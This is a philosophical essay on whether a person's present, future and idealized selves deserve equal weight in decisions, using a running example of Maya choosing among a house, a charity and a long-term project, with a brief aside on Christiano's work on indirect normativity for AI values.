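The best-known arguments for giving every self equal weight are about benefits. Sidgwick's principle was that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." It allows a person to prefer a present good because it is more certain, but not because it is present. John Rawls rejected Sidgwick's utilitarianism but accepted this principle, which *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* describes as a rare point of agreement between leading Kantian and utilitarian philosophers. Parfit (1984) noted in *Rationality and Time* that even people who think morality can override self-interest mostly accept that nobody should postpone a pain if she foresees that the delay will make it much worse.

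Neutrality requires equal concern for every part of a life, which can mean unequal treatment. In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink (2010) compares the neutral person to a parent who cares equally about two children but spends more on the one with a serious disability. The neutral person may put more money into the years when she can get the most out of it. She may even want her misfortunes early and her successes late, if she thinks a life that improves is better as a whole.

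In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that someone who sees no reason now to provide for her later interests fails to see the present as just one time among others in her life. He called this failure dissociation. He thought that a person who ignores everyone else's interests makes a parallel mistake by failing to see herself as just one person among others.

The parallel creates a difficulty, which Sidgwick himself saw, for anyone who wants to be neutral between times but not between people. If an egoist may ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, he must also let his present self ask why it should give up a pleasure for his future self. Brink answers that the person who makes a sacrifice within a life also receives the benefit, whereas someone who bears a loss so that another person can gain more gets nothing back. This lack of compensation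 is why Rawls and Robert Nozick accused utilitarians of ignoring the separateness of persons.

As Dorsey's reply to Brink showed, this assumes that later gains count as much as present ones. A more radical reply is that the present Maya gets nothing back either, because only a later Maya will enjoy the gain. Brink objects that once we divide a person into parts, we have no good place to stop. A momentary slice of Maya is too brief to act or to receive anything. Longer stretches of her life overlap, so any moment belongs to indefinitely many of them, and it becomes unclear whose losses and gains to compare. He concludes that the agent is the whole person. Her present self acts on her behalf, as a government acts for a whole nation.

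Brink also attacks the argument that a person may care less about a later self because she is less connected to it. By that reasoning, an addict has less reason to give up his addiction, and a neo-Nazi less reason to become tolerant, the more thoroughly the change would transform him. Yet prudence obviously recommends self-improvement. Parfit had pointed out that all members of a family are equally relatives, although a cousin has a weaker claim than a child to someone's estate. Brink replies that a life is more like property belonging to the whole family, in which close and distant relatives have equal shares. This is a good reply if the decision-maker is the person as a whole, but someone who thinks that the present self decides for itself will find Parfit's comparison more apt.

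### From benefits to judgments

Being neutral about when benefits occur doesn't settle whose opinion should count. In an example of Nagel's, a person prefers an adventurous life when young and a quiet one when old. Someone who is neutral about timing would try to give her adventure first and quiet later. But her young self also has an opinion about quiet lives. The philosopher Moreno adds numbers to the example, supposing that the young self rates the adventurous life at +10 and the quiet life at −5. A person can be neutral about timing and either count the −5 against a quiet old age or disregard it.

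Nagel doubted that his own argument covered deep changes in values. A person may expect to adopt principles that she now finds pernicious, and to find her present principles pernicious once she does. Nagel saw no basis in her present beliefs for judging what she would then have reason to do, and he suspected that the requirement of prudence might not apply. Brink's *Prudence and Authenticity* (2003) takes up the problem, and its typical case is a young radical who will become cautious with parenthood and middle age. Equal concern for her whole life seems to require her to subordinate her present ideals to ones she doesn't yet share.

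Brink later argues that neutrality survives such conflicts if we consider how good the ideals are. Many conflicts are avoidable. Whether a young socialist becomes a complacent bourgeois probably depends on what he does in the meantime, so if his present ideals are worthwhile, he can act to keep them. If a conflict is unavoidable and the later ideals are better, the person has reason to act on those, even if she can't recognise it yet. If both sets are worthless, she should find a third. Brink recommends neutrality between them only when both are valuable, and about equally so. A young athlete whose training would rule out a later profession should look for a way to succeed substantially at both. If there is none, she may settle for modest success at each, or choose one by a procedure that gives both an equal chance, such as tossing a coin, and pursue it without reserve.

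This gives equal weight to equally good ideals, not to every self. Burri reaches a similar position through a case where the values are not equally good. She imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but expects to prefer charity once she retires. Burri thinks it reasonable to give the retired Fernanda more weight because her values are morally better. Both proposals need a standard of merit that doesn't come from the person's own desires. Brink can supply one, but a subjectivist can't easily.

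Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, comes closer to equality between selves as such. She argues that present and future selves are both agents, equally entitled to pursue their own principles, and that a self's position in time makes no difference to its moral worth. But she doesn't conclude that each self should have an equal share in every decision. The present self may follow its own principles as long as it protects what any later self would need to follow different ones, such as health, income and education. On her account, the young athlete may specialise but must also get a broader education.

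Neutrality about benefits therefore gives limited support to neutrality about judgments. It rules out dismissing a self's opinion just because of its date, but leaves open whether ignorance, bad values or very different values are reasons to count an opinion for less. It also doesn't apply to most hypothetical selves. Maya will never live for a thousand years, so the self at the bottom of her table has no date to be neutral about, and no sacrifice could compensate it.

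### An equal claim for ideal selves

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues for equality on grounds that do not depend on time. He disputes an assumption many philosophers share, that idealizing a person produces a single ideal self. His counterexample is a woman he calls Greenie, who wants the usual things, such as health, happiness and close relationships, and also wants very strongly to protect the environment. With full information, she might see that she would do equally well as a marine biologist, a climate scientist, an investor in green technology, or a violent eco-terrorist with loyal comrades, the intellectual stimulation of planning attacks and an overwhelming sense of purpose.

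Someone who believes in objective values can exclude the terrorist's life because killing people is wrong, but a subjectivist can appeal only to Greenie's desires. Perhaps one ideal self could survey all these lives and find them equally attractive, but then it would have no advice to give. Horne suspects that no single perspective could combine them, because the terrorist would despise a conservationist's comfortable life and the conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist's violence. If so, Greenie has several ideal selves who disagree.

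Horne doubts that we could settle on one of Greenie's ideal selves by choosing the one closest to the actual Greenie, much as some philosophers of science prefer whichever theory requires the fewest changes to what we already believe. Closeness could depend on how many of her present values a self keeps, how strong they are, how long she has had them or how much else follows from them. A subjectivist also can't defend the closest self as richer and more complex than a fanatic with a single cause. An ideal self that starts from a few values will acquire others that cohere with them, so it need not be sparse, and a preference for complicated lives over single-minded ones is another outside value that a subjectivist has no right to use.

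Horne's deeper objections concern the actual self. We idealize because people are often wrong about what they want, so it is odd to give an ideal self more authority because it resembles the uncorrected person. Choosing this way also means treating some of Greenie's ideal selves as more *her* than others, which he thinks is a mistake. Each is Greenie with full information and without errors of reasoning, so each has an equal claim on her.

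Parfit would reject that last step, since on his view the relations that connect one self to another hold to different degrees. Horne also relies on the claim that Greenie's starting point has no normative significance beyond being a set of psychological facts about her. Yet those facts make these selves idealizations of Greenie and not of a stranger. His argument therefore requires her present values to determine which selves have a claim on her, but not how strong each claim is. That position is consistent, but a defender of the closest self can fairly ask why those values shouldn't also affect the strength of the claims.

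Horne's argument for equal claims also applies only to selves who are fully informed and free of error. Maya's present, one-week and ten-year selves are neither. The argument would therefore support giving equal weight to different versions of the most idealized Maya, but not the totals of 18, 24 and 12, which depend mostly on selves who still have a lot to learn.

### Putting the question to a vote

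If ideal selves have equal claims and disagree, they could vote. Horne calls this the democratic solution, and he begins with plurality voting, in which each self names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose Greenie has seven ideal selves: three terrorists, two marine biologists and two climate scientists. The terrorists' second choice is marine biology, and the other four all put terrorism last. Terrorism wins with three votes, even though four of the seven would prefer either alternative. This makes terrorism a Condorcet loser, an option that would lose a head-to-head vote against every other option, and Horne notes that plurality voting sometimes elects one. Requiring a majority would prevent this, but no option would win in Greenie's case because none has four votes.

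The Borda count uses more information. Each self ranks all *n* options, giving *n* − 1 points to its favourite, *n* − 2 to the next and so on down to 0. Among the seven Greenies, marine biology gets 9 points and the other two careers get 6 each. Real voters may find it hard to rank a long list of options, but ideal selves know everything relevant and can do it instantly.

Horne also considers the median voter theorem. It applies when the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other option head to head. If Greenie's careers run from terrorism through marine biology to climate science, the fourth of the seven selves is a marine biologist, and her choice wins. Horne takes this as some support for a hunch that radical selves would cancel each other out and leave a sensible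 option in the centre. But he doubts that careers fall on a line, and he asks why they should be ordered by extremity.

If all four of Maya's selves could vote, the charity would win under each of these methods. Two of the four selves rank it first. It gets 6 Borda points, against 4 for the house and 2 for the project, and it beats each of them by three votes to one.

Voting methods often produce ties, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method based on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Horne is fairly confident that some procedure can overcome these technical problems. He still rejects the democratic solution because it separates people from their own reasons, though he doesn't consider it decisively refuted. Hardly anyone could work out how their ideal selves would vote, let alone in time to act, and someone who did could be unmoved by the result without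 being irrational.

The complaint that people can't work out how their ideal selves would vote is the weaker of the two, since they can't reliably work out what even one ideal self would want. The complaint about motivation is harder to answer, because selves can vote for the same thing for incompatible reasons. Greenie's terrorist self and her climate scientist self might both favour moving to New York, one to find recruits and the other to use the laboratories. A majority for the move would not give the actual Greenie any single reason to go. Horne prefers to let the actual self choose which ideal self to trust, so he keeps the selves' equal claims without giving them equal votes, much as Viganò does.

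### Comparing ratings between selves

Voting requires only that each self rank the options, so it leaves out how strongly a self prefers one to another. The one-week Maya prefers the charity to the house by one point and the ten-year Maya prefers it by six, but the Borda count treats these preferences the same. A weighted sum includes the difference, but it requires all the selves to score the options on a shared scale, an assumption built into Maya's table.

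Pettigrew measures a self's utilities by the risks it would take. The present Maya rates the house at 9, the charity at 5 and the project at 0, so she would be indifferent between the charity for certain and a gamble with five chances in nine of the house and four in nine of the project. But multiplying all her ratings by three or adding ten to each would fit her choices between gambles just as well. If we multiply only the thousand-year Maya's ratings by three, the totals become 18, 30 and 32, and the project wins, even though that self's preferences haven't changed. So equal weights mean little until the selves' ratings are on a common scale.

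The economist John Harsanyi proposed that an observer could compare outcomes for different people by imagining herself in their positions. She would ask whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another. Pettigrew sees the appeal of applying this to different selves, but he points out that the difficult cases are those in which a person can't imagine being the later self. Someone without children may be unable to judge how losing her job now compares with seeing her future child lose a job.

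The zero-one rule is a simpler proposal that looks fair. It sets every self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. The charity still scores highest in Maya's case, with about 2.9 against 2 for the house and 1 for the project. Pettigrew rejects the rule because it makes the value of an outcome depend on what else a person has imagined. Whenever his character Michael imagines a more horrifying scenario, it becomes his worst outcome and takes the value 0. This raises the value of outcomes above it, such as eating a lemon ice cream, even though thinking of a new form of torture doesn't make Michael value ice cream more.

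Pettigrew next looks for outcomes that two selves value equally, since two such outcomes would fix the scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Aneri, who may join the police, might say that she will like chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as much afterwards as she does now. But the value of eating chocolate ice cream depends on the rest of the life in which she eats it. The future officer is certain that she is in the police and likes being there, so for her the outcome includes a career that Aneri now values less.

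The difference between the two flavours in an otherwise identical life may stay the same, which would fix the unit of the scale but not its zero. A common zero is not needed if the same selves count whichever option the person chooses, because adding ten to one self's ratings then raises every option equally. But Aneri the officer exists only if Aneri joins the police, so adding ten to the officer's ratings would favour joining. Maya needs only a common unit, because her hypothetical selves are the same whether she chooses the house, the charity or the project.

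For cases like Aneri's, Pettigrew suggests comparing a change over time with a difference at one time. Suppose the earlier Aneri rates a life in the police at 2 with vanilla ice cream and at 4 with chocolate. Once she is an officer, she judges that she values the chocolate version more than she used to, by as much as she used to prefer chocolate to vanilla, so she now rates it at 6. Two such judgments about different outcomes are enough to fix both the unit and the zero of her new scale. Pettigrew calls this the matching intervals solution, and it is plausible for a person who remembers her former values well. A thousand-year Maya might remember hers, but no actual person can ask her to make the comparison.

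Krister Bykvist would leave some of these ratings out. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) imagines someone who will prefer to be single if she marries and will prefer to be married if she stays single. He argues that how a person would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant, so he would compare how she would feel about marriage while married with how she would feel about single life while single. This still compares two selves, at most one of whom will exist, so it still needs a common scale. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist adds that letting a person's preferences determine what is better for her while her desires determine what is good for her risks incoherence. His restriction on which ratings count fits badly with equal weights for hypothetical selves, because the thousand-year Maya doesn't lead any of the lives that the actual Maya is choosing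 between, and her ratings would presumably count for nothing.

### Alienation

Even with a common scale, Pettigrew's worry about alienation would remain. Defenders of morality can answer the same complaint by saying that morality is supposed to take people beyond their own point of view. Bernard Williams described a partly fictional Paul Gauguin who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti because his obligations at home don't fit what he cares about, and many readers think him self-indulgent for this reason. Pettigrew argues that the same answer fails for decisions about one's own life, because there is nothing immoral or confused in wanting a theory of choice to start from the chooser's point of view. Viganò would challenge this, because she thinks that imprudent acts harm a future self and that prudence is therefore a moral requirement.

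Brink replies that the complaint rests on too narrow an idea of the self. A person extends over time, so the ideals she will hold at seventy are hers as much as the ones she holds now. If she can't avoid a conflict between them, being true to herself means taking account of all her reasonable ideals. This is a fair answer for the retired Fernando, who will be part of Fernando's life, but it doesn't apply to selves who will never be part of it, and their demands are likely to seem the most alien.

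Another possible reply is that equal weights are the right way to assess Maya's options, but that she is still free to act on her present concerns. Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler's stance on time neutrality* (2025), a response to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's criticism of neutrality, similarly suggests that neutrality might apply to impersonal judgments about what is best without applying to personal decisions. This reply would relieve the alienation, but equal weights would no longer determine what Maya should do, and she would need another rule for that.

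### Adapting to oppression

Pettigrew's example of the oppressive regime, in which equal weights told a person to adapt instead of fighting, is one case of a general problem. Let *m* be the rating that her past and present selves give to the unchanged regime, *n* the rating that all three selves give to the improved one, and *k* the rating that her adapted future self gives to the unchanged one. With equal weights, she should adapt whenever

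*k* > 3*n* − 2*m*

In the example, *m* is 2 and *n* is 4, so any *k* above 8 is enough, and the adapted self's rating was 9. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection, after the advice to change one's values when one can't change the world. Equal weights go further than that advice, since they can favor adapting even when a person could have improved the world instead.

The threshold can fall much lower if we count more selves. Suppose we count one self for each year of life, and the person choosing is twenty and expects to live to eighty. Twenty selves rate the unchanged regime at 2, and sixty adapted selves will rate it at *k*. Adapting now wins if *k* is above about 4.7, so her later selves need to like the regime only slightly more than they would have liked the improved society.

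In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) accepts a result of this kind, holding that a prudent person arranges to get what she wants and also changes her desires to fit what she gets. This is sensible advice for someone with an incurable illness, but hard to accept for someone who could make her society less oppressive. Brink can avoid the conclusion by saying that approval of oppression is a worthless ideal and deserves no weight, but that doesn't help with Pettigrew's milder cases of selling out.

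A defender of equal weights could also point out that most people would hate the thought of coming to approve of the regime. If that lowers her past and present ratings of adapting from 2 to 1, the threshold for her future self's rating rises from 8 to 10, and a 9 is no longer enough. But a higher rating from a more enthusiastic convert would still be enough. The objection has less force against selves whose ratings the choice doesn't affect. Maya can't make the project better by becoming fond of it, because her thousand-year self's rating stays at 10 either way.

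### How many selves are there?

Equal weighting also requires someone to decide how many selves to count, and Maya's table has four rows only because whoever drew it up chose four. A thousand years of reflection might begin with physics, religion or solitude, and all three routes might lead to the same ratings. If we count them as three selves instead of one, the totals are 18 for the house, 30 for the charity and 32 for the project. Maya then funds the project, which she finds incomprehensible, although no self has changed its ratings. We could just as well split the present Maya into her Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday selves. If the other three selves are each counted once, the totals are 36 for the house, 34 for the charity and 12 for the project, so she buys the house.

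Voting has the same weakness. If three of the six selves are thousand-year selves, the project wins a plurality vote with three first choices. The Borda count still favours the charity, by 8 points to 6, but it too would favour the project if the number of thousand-year selves rose to six.

Horne counts one ideal self for each consistent set of desires and values from which the idealization could start, including sets with only one member. Suppose Greenie has just six basic desires, all compatible, and each set leads to a different ideal self. That gives 63 selves, and 32 of them start with a desire for meaningful relationships. If we instead describe that desire as two, one for family and one for friends, there are 127 selves, and 96 of them start with at least one of the two. The share of voters who begin by caring about relationships rises from about half to about three quarters, even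 though Greenie's desires are the same.

One remedy is to put similar selves into groups and give each group one share. If all three of the thousand-year Mayas divide a quarter of the weight between them, the charity wins, as it did with four selves. But then someone has to decide how similar two selves must be to share a group, and similarity once more affects how much each self counts. Grouping is easier to defend if the selves' judgments have only evidential weight, since agreement between selves who reason alike adds little evidence. If the judgments have constitutive weight, it is less clear why one self's attitudes should count for less because another self shares them.

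Length is a natural measure for a person who wants to weight the periods of her actual life neutrally, because a year lasts as long at twenty as it does at seventy. Maya can't weight her thousand-year selves this way, because they take up no time in her life, and the number of ways she might have reflected can't be measured in time either.

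## The case for letting endorsement set the weights

When every self had equal weight, adding two more thousand-year selves to Maya's table changed the recommended action. Adding them would change nothing if a self had no weight until the present Maya, or a self she already trusted, accepted it as an authority. Rules of this kind start from the person as she is, and every other self gets its weight from endorsement.

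### Starting from what a person cares about now

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described three versions of the simplest theory of this kind, the present-aim theory. On the instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires. Parfit uses "desires" broadly, to include intentions, projects and other aims. Stronger desires count for more, although several weaker ones can together outweigh the strongest. Desires for mere means don't count. If a man wants to go to a library only to meet a librarian there, and a friend introduces them elsewhere, he has no unfulfilled desire.

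On this version, the retired Fernando has no claim of his own on the pension and counts only as far as the present Fernando cares about him. The ten-year Maya likewise matters only if Maya now wants to act as she would after ten years of reflection. Many people do want something like that, so hypothetical selves can still have a lot of influence.

The deliberative version looks instead to what the person would want, at the time of acting, if she knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and was free from distorting influences. The decision then depends on a nearby hypothetical self, perhaps the one-week Maya. Parfit objected that any desire that survives such deliberation would then give a reason, even Hume's example of preferring the world's destruction to a scratched finger. A defender could define clear thinking to exclude that preference, but she would first have to decide which preferences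 are irrational, and that concedes Parfit's point.

On the critical version, some desires are irrational in themselves, and reason may require others. *Parfit's P*, a chapter on the theory, notes that Parfit thought this version the best. It can deal with people who care too little about their own future. Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* reports that Parfit thought one of the main weaknesses of subjectivism was its inability to account for our intuitions about future reasons. Suppose Erik, who may book a roller coaster ride for his ninetieth year, doesn't care at all about the pain he will be in at that age. The instrumental version gives him no reason to prevent it, however easily he could do so today. The critical version can require him to care, but only by using a standard that doesn't depend on his endorsement.

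One argument for the present-aim theory extends Sidgwick's comparison between times and people. A believer in self-interest may say that a pain is no less painful because it comes later, but Parfit replied that the same is true of a pain that someone else feels. In *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, Adams (1989) denied that treating identity as important and timing as unimportant requires a special argument. Parfit gives rational importance to pain and not to the smell of eucalyptus, without arguing for the difference. If Adams is right, both sides rely on intuition here, and Parfit's argument weakens one objection to the present-aim theory without establishing the theory.

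### Hedden's time-slices

The philosopher Brian Hedden gives a different reason to deny a person's other selves automatic authority. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, he argues that when we judge rationality, two time-slices of one person (that person at two different times) are related in much the same way as two different people. On this view, what someone should believe now doesn't depend directly on what she believes at other times. Her opinions about what her other selves believe play the same role in her thinking as her opinions about what other people believe.

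Hedden argues that whether people rationally have to agree depends on their evidence, not on whether they are the same person. He compares Frank, an imaginary physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new, with physicists at a conference in Frankfurt who defend at least a dozen competing views. Frank seems irrational and the others don't, which suggests that people have to agree with themselves in a way that they don't have to agree with each other. Hedden's explanation is that Frank has the same evidence all day, whereas the physicists at the conference presumably have different evidence. If they had identical evidence, they too would have to agree.

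A review of *Reasons without Persons*, the book in which Hedden develops the view, considers a harder case. Carrie, a student, wants a degree and knows what it requires, but can't keep to a plan long enough to get it. The natural explanation of her irrationality is that her attitudes are too unstable over time. Hedden instead has to find a fault in a single time-slice, such as a moment when she wants the degree but ignores what she knows about how to earn it.

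His main argument comes from puzzles about identity. A machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she has become one of the copies, both or neither. But each copy can work out what to believe from its own evidence without settling that dispute. If this is right, Maya can also decide whether to trust a hypothetical self without knowing whether it would be her. By the same reasoning, that self gains no authority just from being a version of her.

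Someone who follows only her present judgment can be exploited, like Ahmed's Alice, even if only her beliefs change. Suppose a woman thinks a claim E has an even chance of being true. She is 75 per cent confident that another claim, H, is true if E is, but she would be only 65 per cent confident of H after learning E. A bookmaker can offer her two bets now and, if E is true, a third later. She considers each bet fair when she takes it, yet together they cost her five dollars whatever happens. Hedden compares her earlier and later selves to two suspects in a prisoner's dilemma. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if both stayed silent than if both betrayed. Few people would call the suspects irrational for ending up with the worse result.

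The comparison assumes that the two selves are like separate agents, which is the point in dispute. DiGiovanni accepts this assumption in *Against dynamic consistency*, denying that a person is one unified decision-maker across time. Brink took the opposite view, that the agent is the whole person. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* finds compelling reasons on both sides, because someone who trades back and forth at a loss seems irrational, yet may have made no obvious mistake at either moment.

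Hedden's arguments remove some obstacles to letting endorsement set the weights, but he doesn't let people choose which values to trust. He holds that any body of evidence permits only one rational set of ultimate preferences, so on his view the present Maya would have no discretion. Someone who accepts his claims about time but rejects his claim about preferences still has to explain how a person's endorsement gives another self its weight.

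### Choosing a trustee

Horne argues that a person should do what one of her ideal selves would want her to do, the one she would choose to be if she could survey them all. That self serves as her trustee. It acts on its own understanding of her interests and may pursue aims she doesn't yet have, whereas a delegate would follow her present preferences.

Greenie, whose ideal selves include a marine biologist and an eco-terrorist, would therefore be choosing a self rather than an action. This matters because an ideal self shows how an action fits into a whole life, and she might find an action attractive on its own but reject the life that contains it. Horne thinks people already reason a little like this. Someone might turn down a powerful job because she doesn't want to become the person who would succeed in it.

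An obvious objection is that Greenie needed idealizing because she was ill-informed and inconsistent, so it is strange to give her the final say. Horne replies that the idealization is complete by the time she chooses. Every candidate is fully informed and coherent, so she only has to decide between equals. She won't necessarily choose the most familiar one, either. She might look at the eco-terrorist and feel that this is what she has been searching for all along. That answers the charge of conservatism, but it also shows how little the rule protects her, since Horne would have no grounds for calling it a bad choice.

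Horne argues that even if Greenie can choose any ideal self, she can go wrong by switching from one to another, because an earlier choice changes the later candidates. Suppose she commits herself to marine biology, moves to a research station and then starts behaving like a climate scientist. The climate scientist she could have chosen at first is no longer one of her ideal selves, because her starting point now includes the commitment and what she has put into it. A new ideal climate scientist might still tell her to switch, but only after taking both into account.

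The rule has two weaknesses in Maya's case. First, Horne accepts that no actual person can survey all of her ideal selves. The Maya who makes the choice is therefore another hypothetical self, and her decision might depend on which candidates she considers first. Horne's rule requires a definite fact about whom she would choose. Second, she can choose only between fully ideal selves. If the thousand-year Maya is the only one who qualifies, she has no choice and the money goes to the project. Horne expects few people to find all their ideal selves remote and unappealing, since those selves develop from their actual desires. He admits that people who did find them so would take little comfort in choosing among them.

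### Conditions the actual person could accept

The philosopher Connie Rosati gives the actual person something closer to a veto. *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996) defends a form of internalism, the view that nothing can be good for a person unless she is capable of caring about it. Rosati's version has two requirements. First, the person would care about the thing for her actual self under certain improved conditions. Second, when thinking under ordinary good conditions, for example when she is awake, calm, sober and not overlooking readily available information, she would care about what she would want for herself under the improved ones.

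The man with the petrol easily passes both tests. If he knew what was in the bottle, he would want his actual self to leave it alone, and in ordinary circumstances he would care about that informed preference. Maya would probably care in the same way about the views of her one-week self. She might not care what she would want after a thousand years of mental enhancement, and if so, the thousand-year self's rating cannot make the project good for her.

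One attraction of this condition is that it sets a standard the person can meet. Maya's rejection of an idealization doesn't count if she is drunk or panicking, but she doesn't need godlike knowledge for it to count. But someone who thinks that friendship or knowledge benefits people whether or not they could care about it will reject the internalism behind the condition.

Even for those who accept internalism, the condition mainly determines which selves may count, not how to divide the weight between the one-week Maya and the ten-year Maya if both qualify. Her answer may also depend on how someone describes the process of improvement. Maya might care what she would want "if she knew more and thought for longer", but not what she would want if engineers had spent centuries rebuilding her brain, even though both descriptions could be accurate for the same process. The condition is safest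 when she knows in some detail how the improvement works.

### Approving one step at a time

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on an essay about idealized values by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, suggested that a person could approve a series of small changes instead of judging a remote self all at once. People often have good reason to trust a slightly improved version of themselves to decide how to improve further. A tired Maya could leave the question to her rested self, who could ask for a week with the facts. After that week, she could decide whether ten years of reflection would be worthwhile.

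Christiano expected the first steps to be the most useful. Once those steps have removed obvious problems, such as exhaustion or an urgent threat, the person still faces hard questions about which further changes are best and, eventually, what to value. He also thought even simple steps involve value judgments. People have conflicting desires, and a year alone might strengthen different ones than a year among friends.

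Christiano had explored a related idea in work on AI. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines indirect normativity as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state such a goal precisely. His proposal relies on what a person would conclude after deliberating with enormous computing power, and the person can decide during the deliberation how to continue it. He didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

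Asking a person to approve each small change before it happens has an important advantage over asking the final self whether it approves of its own history, because the change can't have produced the approval. But the person can also refuse the first step. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart* worries that many people play status games that make them want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. If their endorsement is decisive, their views will stay as they are.

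A defender of the endorsement rule can treat some of these refusals as mistakes. If a man won't read about another religion because he falsely believes its books are forgeries, his refusal depends on a factual error, as the desire to drink the petrol does. But another man might understand exactly how reading would change him and refuse for that reason. He is like Parfit's Russian nobleman, who foresaw that his ideals would change and tried to bind his later self. The defender has to respect his decision or give up the idea that endorsement is what counts.

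### Carlsmith's dilemma

All of these rules need a way to tell an improvement from a mere change. If idealized attitudes make things valuable, there is no independent truth to test an improvement against, which was the source of Enoch's challenge. Carlsmith therefore considers whether the person's own attitudes could pick out the right idealization, but he sees serious problems with using either her actual attitudes or her idealized ones.

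If her actual attitudes decide how she should reflect, she may be torn about that too, just as she is torn about what to do. Telling her to resolve this by the best method is like telling a divided committee to choose its voting system by using the best voting system. It is also unclear why her views about reflection should outrank her other attitudes. Carlsmith's character Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Both attitudes are desires, and it isn't obvious that the wish should take priority merely because it is about the other desire.

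A deeper problem is that a person would then have no way to correct the attitudes she uses to choose the procedure, because she evaluates everything else she cares about by them and has no further standard for evaluating them. Yet people do seem able to make mistakes about how to reflect. Someone might sincerely favour a method that locks in a false belief on the first day and prevents her from ever discovering the error.

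If Maya's idealized attitudes decide instead, she should use the procedure she would choose if she were idealized, but this doesn't tell her which idealization to start with. She could escape this circle by accepting any procedure that the resulting self would approve of. Carlsmith argues that this test, self-ratification, is too easy to pass. Someone who brainwashed Maya into caring only about paperclips could probably also make her believe the brainwashing had shown her what matters. The thousand-year Maya may likewise be glad of her thousand years, but her approval is weak evidence that the present Maya should trust that process.

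A mixture of actual and idealized attitudes might avoid both problems, but Carlsmith can't find a natural place to stop idealizing. If a person had ten copies of herself think for a thousand years and another ten check every step, she could still ask for a hundred copies, a billion years or another team to check the checkers. Any procedure she treats as final might contain a mistake that a longer one would have caught.

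### Choosing which selves to trust

Carlsmith concludes that a person has to choose, to some extent, which hypothetical self has authority over her, and can't simply discover it. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith replied that the friend didn't have to accept that self's values. Even if the friend would become such a person under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

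On this view, hypothetical selves are advisers to whom a person can defer more or less. Carlsmith would readily listen to a "ghost" version of himself that could observe any place or time but was not much cleverer than he is. He becomes less confident as he imagines stranger versions, up to a self with a brain the size of a galaxy whose ideal world he can't understand. More distant selves get less weight only because he trusts them less, so a remote self that had earned his trust would keep its full weight.

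It is harder to say why such a choice is better than an arbitrary one. If the choice creates the standard, it seems nothing could make it wrong, so it is puzzling that people agonise over it. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out answer, but he thinks the choice differs from picking between two identical bales of hay because the person isn't indifferent. He accepts that she may still hope she isn't making a terrible mistake. One reader added that nobody chooses her advisers from a neutral position, since her history affects which ones look trustworthy. That seems right, and it makes the choice less free than Carlsmith's language sometimes suggests.

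One way for defenders of endorsement to rely less on bare choice is to argue that a person's actual attitudes can be corrected. A person who favours some method of reflection can learn that it would make her give up her love of her family, and reject the method for that reason. Carlsmith himself describes this kind of reconsideration. She can criticise each attitude in light of the others, even though she never sets them all aside at once. This is a good reply to the charge that nothing can correct the method, but it can't guarantee that two reasonable people with similar values would end up with the same method.

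Another reply is that the choice of procedure may not matter much, because most sensible procedures might lead to the same values if they run for long enough. Even if they don't, their results may still overlap a good deal. Carlsmith doubts that many of a person's plausible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he is happy to call such a life a mistake. Partial agreement could guide Maya if nearly all her trusted selves rejected the house but disagreed about what else to do with the money.

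Some people go further and argue that she should act as if the procedures will converge. If they do, she gains by following them, and if they don't, no outcome is better than another, so she loses nothing. Another of Carlsmith's readers objected that this argument works only for someone who has no firm values yet. A person who already cares deeply about something could lose it by deferring to a process she barely understands. She might instead use reflection to fill gaps in her values while protecting the convictions she is sure of. The present Maya, who rates the house at 9 but would listen to a week's worth of facts, could reasonably take this approach.

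### Why the order of steps matters

Reflection may also fail to converge because it can be path-dependent, meaning that its endpoint depends on the order in which a person reads, learns or experiences things, even if she eventually gets through everything on the list. This is common in ordinary life. In Carlsmith's illustration, a man meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to another state with her, reads Seneca and begins spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might have found Seneca dull when he eventually read him.

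A simple model shows how this could happen to Maya. Suppose she rates the charity at 5, and each book she reads moves her rating halfway towards its author's. One author, an enthusiast, rates the charity at 10, and the other, a sceptic, rates it at 0. If she reads the enthusiast first, her rating rises to 7.5 and then falls to 3.75. If she reads the sceptic first, it falls to 2.5 and then rises to 6.25. Suppose also that her rating of the house stays at 5. After finishing both books, she buys the house if she read the enthusiast first and gives to the charity if she read the sceptic first.

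Maya might have approved of reading either book at either point, so step-by-step endorsement allows both routes. She can use it to judge which changes are acceptable, but not where she should end up. Real readers may be less easily swayed by the most recent book, and someone who remembers both arguments could compare them and correct for the order. But that person's method of comparison may also have come from something they read earlier.

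The setting can have a similar effect. A person who imagines reflecting for centuries usually imagines that the world is paused and nobody needs rescuing in the meantime. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that people often commit to a cause because something is urgent. If Maya reflected in complete safety, she might come to care more about designing a perfect future than about preventing malaria, without learning anything that counts against the charity. It is unclear whether safety would remove a distortion from her judgment or introduce one.

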